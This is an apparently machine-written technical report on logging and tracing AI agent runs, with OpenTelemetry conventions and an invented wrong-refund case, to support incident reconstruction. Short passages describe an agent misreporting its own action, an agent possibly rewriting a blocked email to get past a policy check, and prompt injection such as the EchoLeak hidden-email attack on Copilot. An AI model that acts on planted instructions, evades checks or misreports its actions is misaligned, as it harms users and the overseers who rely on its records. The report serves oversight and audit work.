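# Recording AI Agent Runs So That Failures Can Be Reconstructed

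## AI agents, their runs and what it means to reconstruct a failure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, has it carried out, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and draft legal documents. Many agents can change outside systems, for example by deleting a database row or sending a payment. These changes are called side effects. When a side effect does harm, someone has to reconstruct the failure, which means using the records made during the run to try to establish what led to the harm. Reconstruction depends heavily on what those records contain, because a run can take hundreds of steps and its last message often doesn't show that anything went wrong.

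### How a run proceeds

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles its input, carries out its actions and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A run starts when the harness assembles the first input. For Codex, this consists of general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about file and network permissions, any instructions from the user's settings, a note of the current folder and, finally, the user's request.

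The model reads this input and may begin its response with reasoning text, or chain of thought, which it writes for itself before it answers or acts. Then it either writes a message to the user or makes a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model produces reasoning and a call to the function `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the printed file to the old input, and sends this longer input back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call.

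Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the software behind Claude Code, using the example of a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. If the user's settings forbid a call, the model receives a refusal instead of a result and typically tries something else, so a run can contain calls that were never carried out. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

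Each choice in a run depends on the context window, which is everything the model receives as input for one step, up to a fixed length. Long runs exceed that length, so the harness uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The model may then be working from that summary instead of the text it originally read. The closing message is a poor guide to what happened during the run. Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it changed on the user's machine, but the run still ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

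### A refund to the wrong customer

In an invented example, an online shop has a support agent that may pay refunds of up to €100 without approval. A customer, Ana Silva, writes that she returned a lamp but has not received her €84 refund. The agent makes twelve tool calls and then replies to her. The shop's ordinary action log records the time, tool name and status of each call.

| Step | Entry in the action log | What happened |
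|---|---|---|
| 3 | `search_notes`, ok | The search returns a staff note from the time when the shop merged two customer databases. According to the note, some people have two accounts under one name; their orders may sit on the newer account, but refunds belong on the older one. |
| 5 | `find_customer`, ok | Two accounts come back under the name Ana Silva, with different addresses. |
| 8 | `get_order`, ok | The lamp is on the newer account. |
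| 12 | `issue_refund`, ok | €84 goes to the older account, C-2087, which belongs to a different Ana Silva. |
| 13 | (no tool call) | The agent writes: "Your refund of €84 is on its way." |

The final message has the right amount and the right reason, and the action log lists twelve successful calls. Neither shows that anything went wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between covering an action and making it recoverable. A log can do the first without the second, as when it records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back.

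If the shop had also logged the arguments, the investigator would see account C-2087 at step 12 and know that the money went to the wrong person, but not why. The model may have confused two account numbers, the lookup tool may have returned a faulty record, an attacker may have planted an instruction in a document, or a bug in the harness may have altered the call before it was sent. Each cause needs a different fix. The text that entered the context window at step 3, nine steps before the harm, points to the real cause. But by the time the customer complains, a colleague may have corrected the note, and a new search would return a harmless page. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), who drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain, also warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly and leave no trace.

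The example is realistic. Kirgis and colleagues collected test results in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical failure of a long task as a silent early mistake that later stages carry forward.

### Trajectory and execution trace

The obvious remedy is to keep every call and every result in full. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents…*, define such a record formally and show what it misses. They write the trajectory of a run as a sequence of events,

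T = (e₁, …, e_N),

where each event is either a call (τ, α), with tool name τ and arguments α, or a return (τ, β), with result β. Step 12 of the refund run contributes two events: a call to `issue_refund` with the account and the amount, and a return with the value "ok".

Let σ₀ be the state of the environment (the systems the agent acts on) before the run, and let σⱼ be its state after the j-th completed call. The execution trace is the pair (T, Σ), where Σ = (σ₀, …, σₘ). In the refund run, σ₁₁ and σ₁₂ are the states just before and just after the payment. The trajectory records only "ok" for the payment, but the two states would show whether money left the shop, which card it went to, and whether it left once or twice.

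Menzo and colleagues, like many others, use "trajectory" for a wider record that also includes prompts, model outputs, errors and human interventions. An execution trace, as Fu and colleagues use the term, also differs from a trace in distributed tracing, which is a tree of timed operations.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that runs a script called `audit.py` while editing a document. Hidden code in the script creates an unauthorised directory, which a later cleanup step removes. The trajectory shows that the script ran, but the final state of the machine is clean, so the violation appears only in the states in between. A reader of the trajectory could also infer harm that never occurred, because a recorded call does not prove a consequence. For example, malicious code that relies on the download program `curl` does nothing on a machine that lacks it.

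Recording a complete Σ is impractical because it would mean copying whole filesystems and databases after every call. Fu and colleagues avoid this by writing their security rules first and then observing only the parts of the environment that the rules refer to. This suits testing before deployment, but an investigator often learns which rule matters only after the harm has occurred. Whoever runs an agent therefore has to guess in advance which outside states to record. The payment ledger is an easy guess for a refund agent, but the choice is much harder for a coding agent that can run any command.

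### What a reconstruction has to establish

An investigator needs to know what the agent saw, what it did, under whose authority it acted, what changed outside it, and why it acted as it did. The investigator can have good evidence on one of these points and none on another.

What the agent saw is the exact input at a given step, and often no single party has all of it. The provider supplies the model, and the operator runs the agent built on it. In Codex, the provider's server adds a system message and decides the order of the opening parts of the input, so a copy of the request the harness sent does not exactly match the input the model received. Kirgis and colleagues call reconstructing this input "non-trivial" even in controlled tests.

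An agent's actions include its failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, a person approves the second version, and the agent sends it. An auditor who sees only that the agent read the records and sent an email cannot tell whether it followed the rules throughout or worked around one. The source of the record also matters. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, the first question after an incident is what crossed the network, regardless of what the agent's own software logged, and the second is whether anyone could have edited the record.

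An agent's authority is the power to act that another party has granted it. If the support agent acted with the rights of the Ana Silva who wrote in, then an access control failed, because no customer should be able to send money to a stranger's account. If it acted under its own service account with the right to refund anybody, the controls worked as designed, but the agent had been granted too much authority. An action log that doesn't record identities is consistent with both explanations. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the record cannot be used to determine whether the agent complied. For example, if the shop's policy had required a person's approval for refunds above €50, a log without an approval field would not show whether this refund broke the policy, however many entries it contained.

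The reason for an agent's action is the hardest part of a run to establish. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent diagnosing database failures checks the same network component. In one run it is working through every layer in order, and in the other it has noticed a telling code in an error message. The calls and stored states are identical, so a log of actions cannot distinguish the two runs. Vispute and Kadam propose having the agent write down its intent at each step, but they concede that such statements are self-reports and may be rationalisations. In one case they give, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its call had gone to Ashburn. It is therefore best to treat an agent's stated reason as a claim to check against the calls and, where possible, against a replay, in which the investigator runs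 the agent again from recorded inputs.

Existing logs are more useful for some of these questions than for others. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that inputs, outputs and timings are common in agent logs, while reasoning and permissions are less common. According to the paper, this is because software can observe a call directly, but someone has to build a way to expose the reasoning or attach the permission.

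### Causes and the information that tests them

Even a well-supported explanation of a failure may involve causes at several levels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation and other fields where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. It proposes a framework that sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

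- **System factors** stem from development and stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness code.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation: an unclear task, a tool that is broken or too powerful, information that is missing, false or malicious.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or executes. They lie closest to the harm and arise from the other two groups. The label describes behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

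The framework links each suspected cause to the information that could test it, which makes it useful in practice. User prompts, external content such as web pages, and the version, access requirements, errors and state of each tool help in examining contextual factors. System documentation, change logs and logs from the parts of the harness help in examining system factors. Reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help with all three groups. Exact model versions, random seeds and access to the system itself are mainly useful for re-creating the incident.

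The refund run has a possible cause in each of the three groups. The staff note was out of date (contextual), which the retrieved text would confirm. The search function returned old notes without checking their age (system), and its logs and change history would show whether it had always done so. The model treated two accounts with different addresses as belonging to one person (a cognitive error, of understanding), which the output of `find_customer` and the reasoning text could support or undermine. The repairs would fall to different people: the staff who maintain the notes, the engineers who maintain the harness, and perhaps the provider. The framework generates hypotheses but has no rule for deciding which of several true factors made the difference. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete and that the science behind the cognitive group is young. Pustozerova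 and colleagues extend the list of information to cover deliberate attacks, adding reads and writes of the agent's memory, trust boundaries, the chain of delegation and messages between agents.

Ezell and colleagues also claim that public incident reports lack nearly everything on their list. The main databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they contain no activity logs, system details or information about tools. This argument is based on how the databases gather entries, not on a count of what the entries contain, but the EchoLeak case supports it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe the attack, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell from them whether the model mistook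 the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those are different faults, so an outsider cannot judge whether the patch fixed the right one.

Companies have since published accounts of some of their own agents' incidents, which helps, but they still decide what to disclose. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the logging articles of the EU's AI Act require operators to keep logs for at least six months but do not name specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include model versions, tool descriptions and redacted logs, while developers and operators keep the full inputs and outputs for investigators who request them.

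For the five questions, the records to keep are these:

| Question | Record that answers it | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The full model input at each step, including the text and version of every retrieved document and anything the agent read from memory | The staff note as it stood at step 3 |
| What did it do? | Every tool call with its arguments and result, including blocked and failed attempts | `issue_refund` for €84 to account C-2087 |
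| Under whose authority? | The identity and permissions behind each call, the chain of delegation and any human approval | A service account with the right to refund up to €100 unapproved |
| What changed outside? | The state of the affected system before and after the call, preferably from that system's own records | The ledger entry for a payment to the other Ana Silva |
| Why did it act so? | Reasoning text, to compare with the calls; system prompt, model version and harness version, for a replay | Whether the money still goes to C-2087 when the note is absent |

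## Distributed tracing and the practice of incident review

The records of an agent's run come from several programs, often on different machines, so an investigator first has to work out which entries belong together. Large web companies had this problem long before agents existed and solved much of it with distributed tracing, in which every program that works on a request labels its records with a shared identifier. They also developed incident review, a way of investigating failures with those records. Many tools for recording agents build on distributed tracing and have the same limits.

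### Spans and trees

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a tracing system that Google had been running for two years. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each maintained by a different team. An engineer who saw that searches were slow often couldn't guess which service was at fault.

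Dapper records the work on each request as a tree of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. The root span has no parent. All spans in the tree carry the same trace identifier, so a program can rebuild the tree by collecting the spans with that identifier and attaching each one to its parent. With shortened identifiers, part of the tree for the refund run might look like this:

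```
trace 4bf9
refund run                        span a1, no parent
├─ search_notes                   span b3, parent a1
├─ get_order                      span b8, parent a1
└─ issue_refund                   span c2, parent a1
   └─ payments service: refund    span d4, parent c2
      └─ ledger: new entry        span e6, parent d4
```

The parent links tie the ledger entry to one particular tool call, even if the shop paid several refunds in the same second. Other systems of the time inferred such links statistically from the timing of messages, which needs more data and is less precise. Explicit identifiers require instrumentation, the code that emits the spans. Tracing that relies on every programmer's cooperation tends to break because of bugs and omissions, so Google put the instrumentation into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already shared.

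### How identifiers travel

Dapper worked inside one company. Elsewhere, each tracing vendor had its own way of passing identifiers along, which caused trouble when a request crossed from one vendor's system to another's. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard first issued in 2020, sets a common format. The calling service adds a header named `traceparent` to its HTTP request. One of the standard's examples is `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`, which has four fields:

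| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | `00` | The version of the format |
| trace-id | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The whole trace, as 16 bytes in hexadecimal |
| parent-id | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's span, as 8 bytes in hexadecimal |
| trace-flags | `01` | Eight on/off bits, of which only the last has a meaning so far; here it is on, so the caller may have recorded its part of the trace |

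The receiving service creates a span with a new identifier and records `00f067aa0ba902b7` as its parent. When it calls another service, it sends the same trace-id but puts its own span's identifier in the third field. Passing these identifiers from one service to the next is called context propagation.

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands. A program that starts a command on the same machine sends it no HTTP header, but does pass it named text values called environment variables. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* specifies how to use these variables for tracing. The parent process copies its environment, writes the trace context into the copy as `TRACEPARENT` and starts the child with that copy. The child reads the variable at startup and attaches its spans to the parent's. Each child gets its own copy, so the contexts of several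 children stay separate.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting traces and similar data. Its parent foundation, the CNCF, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026). Its rules for passing context through environment variables are newer. They reached release-candidate status in July (Datadog, 2026), and the project was still asking for help stabilizing them in September (OpenTelemetry, *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation*, 2026). The specification is now marked "stable".

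Some agent software already uses the method. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on in Claude Code, each shell command inherits a `TRACEPARENT` that points to the span for that command. If the agent starts a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the task), the subagent's spans appear below the tool call that started it. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar option for its agent toolkit, which can carry the trace context in the messages between an application and the agent.

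`TRACEPARENT` has no effect unless the command emits spans of its own, and ordinary commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, do not. Claude Code also does not pass its commands the settings that determine where telemetry goes, so an instrumented script needs its own settings. Any program in the chain can change or clear `TRACEPARENT`, so a parent link does not prove where a command came from.

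### Broken links

Suppose that the shop's payments service ignores the header. It then starts a new trace, and the single tree becomes two:

```
trace 4bf9                 trace 91c2
refund run                 payments service: refund
├─ search_notes, ok        └─ ledger: new entry, ok
├─ get_order, ok
└─ issue_refund, ok
```

Neither trace tree looks damaged. An investigator who starts from the agent finds a successful call with nothing below it, while one who starts from the ledger finds a payment with no link to an agent. Either investigator would have to match the call to the payment by account, amount and time.

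In Dapr, software that runs multi-step workflows, the incoming request, the workflow and each step's outgoing calls all used to appear as separate traces. OpenTelemetry's *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* explains that Dapr's workflow engine talks to the application over one long-lived connection. Individual messages on that connection don't carry their own headers as ordinary requests do, so workflow steps reached the application without the trace context that would link them to a parent. The developers fixed this by writing the trace context into every message.

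An outdated identifier causes a different fault. *(RFC)Architecture Design*, a post on the forum for the build server Jenkins, reports that `TRACEPARENT` did not update correctly for steps inside a build stage. As a result, shell commands appeared in the trace outside the stage that had run them. Claude Code avoids a similar mistake by ignoring any inherited `TRACEPARENT` in interactive sessions, where the value might be left over from something else.

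Spans can also be missing altogether. Claude Code exports traces every five seconds by default and loses any unsent data if the process is killed. According to Anthropic, if the receiving server is unreachable, the agent carries on and, by default, the application sees no error. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that an agent did not act.

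### Sampling and rare failures

Tracing every request raised the average response time of a Google web search cluster by 16.3%, whereas tracing one request in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, used the lower rate. This practice, called sampling, suits very busy services. At 10,000 requests a second, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 occurs 86,400 times a day, and sampling at this rate still records it about 84 times.

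Agents usually run far less often. Take 100,000 runs with a failure in one of every 10,000, which makes ten failing runs. If the operator keeps a random 1% of traces, the chance that at least one failing trace survives is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or about 10%. To raise it to 95%, the operator would have to keep about 26% of all traces. Even that would be of limited use to someone investigating a particular customer's complaint, since the chance that any given run's trace survives is just the sampling rate.

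The calculation assumes head sampling, which OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* defines as deciding as early as possible whether to keep a trace, without examining the whole trace. The decision usually depends on the trace identifier and a target percentage, so all services keep or drop the same traces. Head sampling cannot guarantee that it will keep traces with errors. Tail sampling decides after considering all or most of a trace's spans, so it can keep every trace that contains an error, took too long or has some chosen attribute, but it needs machines that can store large numbers of spans until it decides.

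Tail sampling would save the refund run only with the right rule. A rule that keeps traces with errors would miss it, because all twelve calls returned "ok". A rule that keeps every trace containing `issue_refund` would save it, but only an operator who had already identified refunds as risky would write one. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling agent traces at all. According to OpenTelemetry's guidance, sampling may be inappropriate at tens of small traces per second or fewer. A hundred thousand runs a day is little more than one per second, although the trace of a long agent run is not small.

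### Reviewing an incident

Site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping large services running, provides a method for using the evidence from traces. After a serious failure, the team writes a postmortem, an account of the incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the work needed to prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to define in advance which events require one. Common triggers include any data loss and any monitoring failure.

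The core of such an account is a timeline, in which each entry should rest on a record instead of someone's memory. In the refund case, the note's edit history dates the outdated text and its correction, the trace gives the order of the calls, and the ledger gives the time of the payment. The clocks behind these records may disagree. Sigelman and colleagues handle this by relying on the fact that the caller must send a request before the server receives it, and the server must send the reply before the caller receives it. If the harness sent the refund call at 14:02:10 and got the answer at 14:02:12, the payment happened between those times on the harness's clock, even if the ledger lists it at 14:01:55.

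A blameless review looks for contributing causes without blaming a person or team. It assumes that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google reports that, in its experience, this makes systems more reliable. The approach is also useful for agents, because concluding that "the model made a mistake" can end an inquiry as early as concluding that "the engineer made a mistake". Asking what information the agent had leads directly to the staff note. The assumption of good intentions transfers less well, because an investigation may have to establish whether the agent was trying to follow its instructions.

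Looking for several causes also keeps reviewers from stopping too soon. Google's invented example of a postmortem, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces in conference slides, describes a 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service after the discovery of a new sonnet. The outage came from exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak that occurred when searches failed. A team that blamed only the load might have bought more servers and left the leak in place. Similarly, in the refund case, correcting only the note would leave the flaw in the search tool.

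### Where the methods fall short for agents

A conventional trace follows a request through a system. For an ordinary service, the request and the program's code explain much of what happens next, so Dapper could omit message contents for privacy and still show where the time went. For an agent, the request is only part of the input. In the refund run, the staff note led to the payment, but a tree of names and timings doesn't contain the note's text. Claude Code's spans omit prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs by default. If an operator turns on output recording, the software truncates each output to 60 KB by default and records no output for a call that raises an error.

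Long agent runs are also hard to trace. Honeycomb's *Exotic Trace Shapes* lists the assumptions behind common tracing tools: a user asks for something, several systems produce one response, and the work is over when the user receives it. But some workloads last days or weeks. Tracing software normally exports a span when the span ends, so the root span of a three-day run arrives after three days, or never if the process crashes. A tail sampler has to hold the other spans until then or decide whether to keep the trace before it is complete. Claude Code keeps its traces shorter by starting a new root span for each user prompt. An investigator can use the session identifier to gather a session's traces, but the parent links will not show that an action after the fortieth prompt followed from a file the agent read after the second.

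A span's status is also a poor guide to whether an action was right. Claude Code gives the spans for model requests and tool executions an error status when they record a failure, such as a command that crashes. A payment to the wrong customer would not be marked as an error if the tool ran normally. Even for conventional software, Sigelman and colleagues found Dapper generally more useful for performance problems than for faults.

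Finally, the tree shows only influence that passes through a call. Dapper had this weakness too. A request could be slow because others were queued ahead of it, and when a system combined several requests into one disk write, only one of their traces appeared responsible for the write. Agents can affect one another with far more lasting consequences. One agent may write a list of unused databases to a shared file on Monday, and another may read the file on Tuesday and delete everything on the list. An ordinary text file carries no trace identifier, so the two runs produce two complete but unconnected trees. To connect them, investigators need a record of which version of the file each agent wrote or read. If an agent had written the staff note in the refund case, the trace of the refund run would lead back no further than the search that returned the note.

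## OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Programmers can record whatever they like in a span. If one team records the name of the model as `model` and another as `llm_name`, an investigator who searches for one will miss the spans that use the other. A semantic convention is an agreement on the names and meanings of such entries. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), a convention lets people working separately on different libraries and in different programming languages produce telemetry that can be searched with the same queries.

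OpenTelemetry has been developing conventions for generative AI, whose names start with `gen_ai`, since 2024. They set out how software should describe an agent's run and what it should omit unless the operator asks for it. The information omitted by default includes most of what would explain the refund to the wrong Ana Silva.

### Span types and attributes

An attribute is a named value attached to a span, such as `gen_ai.request.model` with the value `gpt-4`. Each attribute has a requirement level. A required attribute must always be present, and a conditionally required one must be present when a stated condition holds, such as "if the operation ended in an error". Software should normally include recommended attributes but record opt-in attributes only when someone turns them on.

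The table lists the main spans in the April 2026 versions of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Operation | Span name | Main attributes | Opt-in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (a call to the model) | `chat {model}` | Required: operation, provider. Conditionally required: requested model, conversation identifier, random seed, error type. Recommended: model that answered, response identifier, temperature, token counts | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
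| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent {agent}` | Required: operation, provider. Conditionally required: the agent's identifier, name and version, conversation identifier | Instructions and messages |
| Tool execution | `execute_tool {tool}` | Required: operation. Conditionally required: error type. Recommended: tool name, call identifier | Arguments, result |
| Retrieval (a search for documents) | `retrieval {data source}` | Required: operation. Conditionally required: data source identifier, error type | Query text, documents |

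An inference span has separate attributes for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives the example of a request for `gpt-4o` that might go to a dated version, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An investigator who wants to replay the run needs the dated name, but OpenTelemetry only recommends recording it. The provider's name is less reliable. It reflects the instrumentation's best knowledge, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may be wrong because several companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's.

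Tool spans are easily left out of a trace, because automatic instrumentation often covers the library that calls the model, but the operator's own code usually runs the tools. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument tool calls by hand. Otherwise, the trace may show that the model generated a refund request but not whether the harness carried it out. Agents that run on another company's service present a similar problem, because the operator's software records the call to the agent but may not record any of the steps inside it.

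The April text has no spans for persistent memory, the information an agent saves and reads back in later sessions. By August, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) listed memory operations among the current conventions, along with a `plan` operation for agents. The documentation of Latitude, a monitoring platform that accepts these spans, lists the memory operations as `create_memory`, `update_memory`, `upsert_memory` (create or update), `delete_memory` and `search_memory`. A `delete_memory` call without a record identifier erases everything in the store, so whether the call included one could matter a great deal in an investigation.

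OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools and data. For each call, the agent's side emits one span and the tool server emits another. The spans' attributes include the method, the tool name, the session identifier and the request's number within the protocol. The server's span appears beneath the agent's only if both sides pass on the trace context. According to Greptime, when a tool span already covers an MCP call, the instrumentation should add the MCP details to that span instead of creating a duplicate.

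### What is off by default

Everything in the table's last column is off by default, so a default trace contains the order and duration of the operations, the names of models and tools, token counts and errors. It contains none of the text that the model read or wrote, and none of the tools' arguments or results.

Early versions of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and completions as long as users could turn the capture off. Under the current version, instrumentation should leave them out by default and let users turn capture on.

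*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives the setting for content capture as `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`. Its default is `NO_CONTENT`, and the alternatives are `SPAN_ONLY`, `EVENT_ONLY` and `SPAN_AND_EVENT`. In May, Greptime gave a longer name, ending in `CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, with the value `true`. An operator who sets a variable that the installed software doesn't recognise may get no content and no warning. Checking a test trace for an actual prompt would reveal the problem.

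Turning on the retrieval attributes would still not preserve the staff note that misled the refund agent. OpenTelemetry asks that each retrieved document have at least an identifier and a relevance score, and its example contains nothing else:

```
[{"id": "doc_123", "score": 0.95},
 {"id": "doc_456", "score": 0.87},
 {"id": "doc_789", "score": 0.82}]
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions don't require the retrieval span to include the note's text or version number. If a colleague corrected the note after the refund, an investigator who looked it up by its identifier would find the corrected version.

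The input messages are much more useful. They contain the results of earlier tool calls, including the text of the note. The message format has separate parts for ordinary text, tool calls with their arguments, and tool responses. A complete set of input messages can therefore supply most of what the tool and retrieval spans omit, but the conventions allow instrumentation to filter or truncate messages. The attribute for a tool's result covers only successful executions. For a failed call, the tool span has an error category, and any longer error text that the model read would be in the input to the next model call.

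### Three patterns for content

OpenTelemetry offers developers three ways to handle system instructions, inputs and outputs.

- **Record none.** This is the default.
- **Record them on spans.** The text goes into the three message attributes. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the trace store complies with them, for example in testing before release.
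- **Store them externally.** The text goes into a separate store and the span holds a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the store can have its own access rules.

Instrumentation can also put the text into an event named `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details`. An event is a separate record, which an operator can store apart from the trace and keep for a different length of time. Wang notes that this event is not yet supported in every programming language.

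External storage can work through an upload hook, a function that the operator writes and the instrumentation calls from inside the same program. For a model call, the hook receives the instructions, inputs and outputs together with the span, and can copy the text to the store. Instrumentation that supports hooks should call a configured hook regardless of the sampling decision and whether the content attributes are on. An operator could then keep 1% of traces but the messages from every run, which would largely prevent sampling from losing a rare failure. But the conventions make support for hooks optional, and they recommend calling the hook regardless of sampling rather than require it. An operator can test this behavior by dropping every trace for a few runs and checking whether the messages still reach the store.

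When the sampler drops a span, it also drops the span's reference to the stored messages. The messages remain, but nothing in the trace system points to them. Since the hook receives the span, it can save the trace and span identifiers next to the messages. An investigator could then start from the messages and look for matching records in other systems.

The hook can also change the messages, for instance to remove a customer's address. If the operator records content on spans too, the instrumentation should record the changed values after the hook has run. The two copies would then agree even if the hook had removed the sentence that misled the model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either matches what the model read. To interpret the record, an investigator needs the version of the hook's code that was in use during the run.

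In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions did not yet define a format for references to the external store and contained only a note to "document a common approach to record references to externally stored content". There is no sign that OpenTelemetry has defined one since. Operators therefore have to invent their own formats, and software that can follow one company's references may not be able to follow another's.

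### A three-step run under each pattern

Suppose the refund agent had needed only three tool calls: it searches the staff notes, finds the customer and pays the refund. With instrumentation for both the model and the tools, the trace would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent support-agent
├─ chat {model}                  asks for search_notes
├─ execute_tool search_notes
├─ chat {model}                  reads the note, asks for find_customer
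├─ execute_tool find_customer
├─ chat {model}                  reads two accounts, asks for issue_refund
├─ execute_tool issue_refund
└─ chat {model}                  reads "ok", writes to Ana Silva
```

The remarks on the right are explanations and are not part of the trace. What an investigator could learn depends on the pattern the shop had chosen:

| Question | No content | Content on spans | Content stored externally |
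|---|---|---|---|
| What did the search return? | Unknown | The note's text, in the second model call's input | The same text, in the store |
| Which accounts did the agent find? | Unknown | Both accounts, in the third call's input | The same details, in the store |
| Where did the model ask to send the money? | Unknown | Account C-2087, in the third call's output | The same request, in the store |
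| What remains if the sampler drops the trace? | Nothing | Nothing | The messages, if the hook ran |
| Who can read the content? | Nobody | Anyone with access to the traces | Only people with access to the store |

If no content is recorded, the investigator has little beyond token counts. In a sample trace from Greptime, the model's input grows from 1,523 tokens before a tool call to 2,841 after it. The investigator can tell that about 1,300 tokens entered the context window, but not what they were. Even this depends on consistent counting, and Holloran points out that OpenAI's input count includes tokens reused from a cache, while Anthropic's leaves them out. For an input of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 from the cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. The conventions call for the total, so instrumentation that copies Anthropic's figure unchanged would make a long input look short.

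With content recorded on spans, the investigator can answer the questions about the note and the accounts, provided that nothing truncated the messages. But the messages show the account number the model requested, and a bug in the harness could have changed it before the payment. To check for that, the investigator would want the payment ledger and the arguments on the `execute_tool` span, which need their own opt-in. The messages could also lack the result of `issue_refund`. That result would first appear in the input to the fourth model call, which would never happen if the program crashed just after the payment.

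### Reasons to leave content out

There are several arguments for OpenTelemetry's default of not recording prompts. Prompts are long, which makes them expensive to store, and some exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces. They often contain personal information, which may create legal obligations. People investigating why a service is slow usually don't need to read customers' messages. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

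Investigators object that the sensitive content is often the evidence they need. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, says an engineer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in the rows, but usually has to read the prompt and the completion to find out why a model gave a bad response. The shop could turn on message capture after Ana Silva complained, but that would not recover the messages from the run that had already sent her money to someone else.

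External storage is the best option for an agent that can cause serious harm. It keeps the text away from people who only need timings, and it lets the operator delete the text on a separate schedule. It does not remove the cost or the legal duties. Greptime claims that most teams end up using it in production, but gives no figures and sells a database for the purpose. A team has to build the store and write or install the hook, while the default leaves content out and takes no work. Many traces will therefore lack content because nobody decided whether to record it.

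Another criticism is that the attributes identify the software but not who authorised its actions. In the refund run, they could record the agent's name and version, the model and the conversation. The April text has no attribute for the customer whose request the agent was handling, the service account that paid the refund, the €100 limit or a human approval. Even the agent's name and version are only what the application reported. An operator can add custom attributes for users and approvals, but other companies' tools will not be able to interpret them.

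### Versions and present status

OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, and by May OpenTelemetry's *Releases* listed the first conventions for calls to models. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, a talk by a Datadog engineer, describes the versions of mid-2024 as sparse, with nothing for tools, agents or retrieval. Most of the present vocabulary came later, as the version list from Greptime and the account of the move by Wang show:

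| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New way of recording messages; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and call details; an event for the results of quality evaluations |
| 1.39 | MCP conventions |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans; counts of cached tokens |
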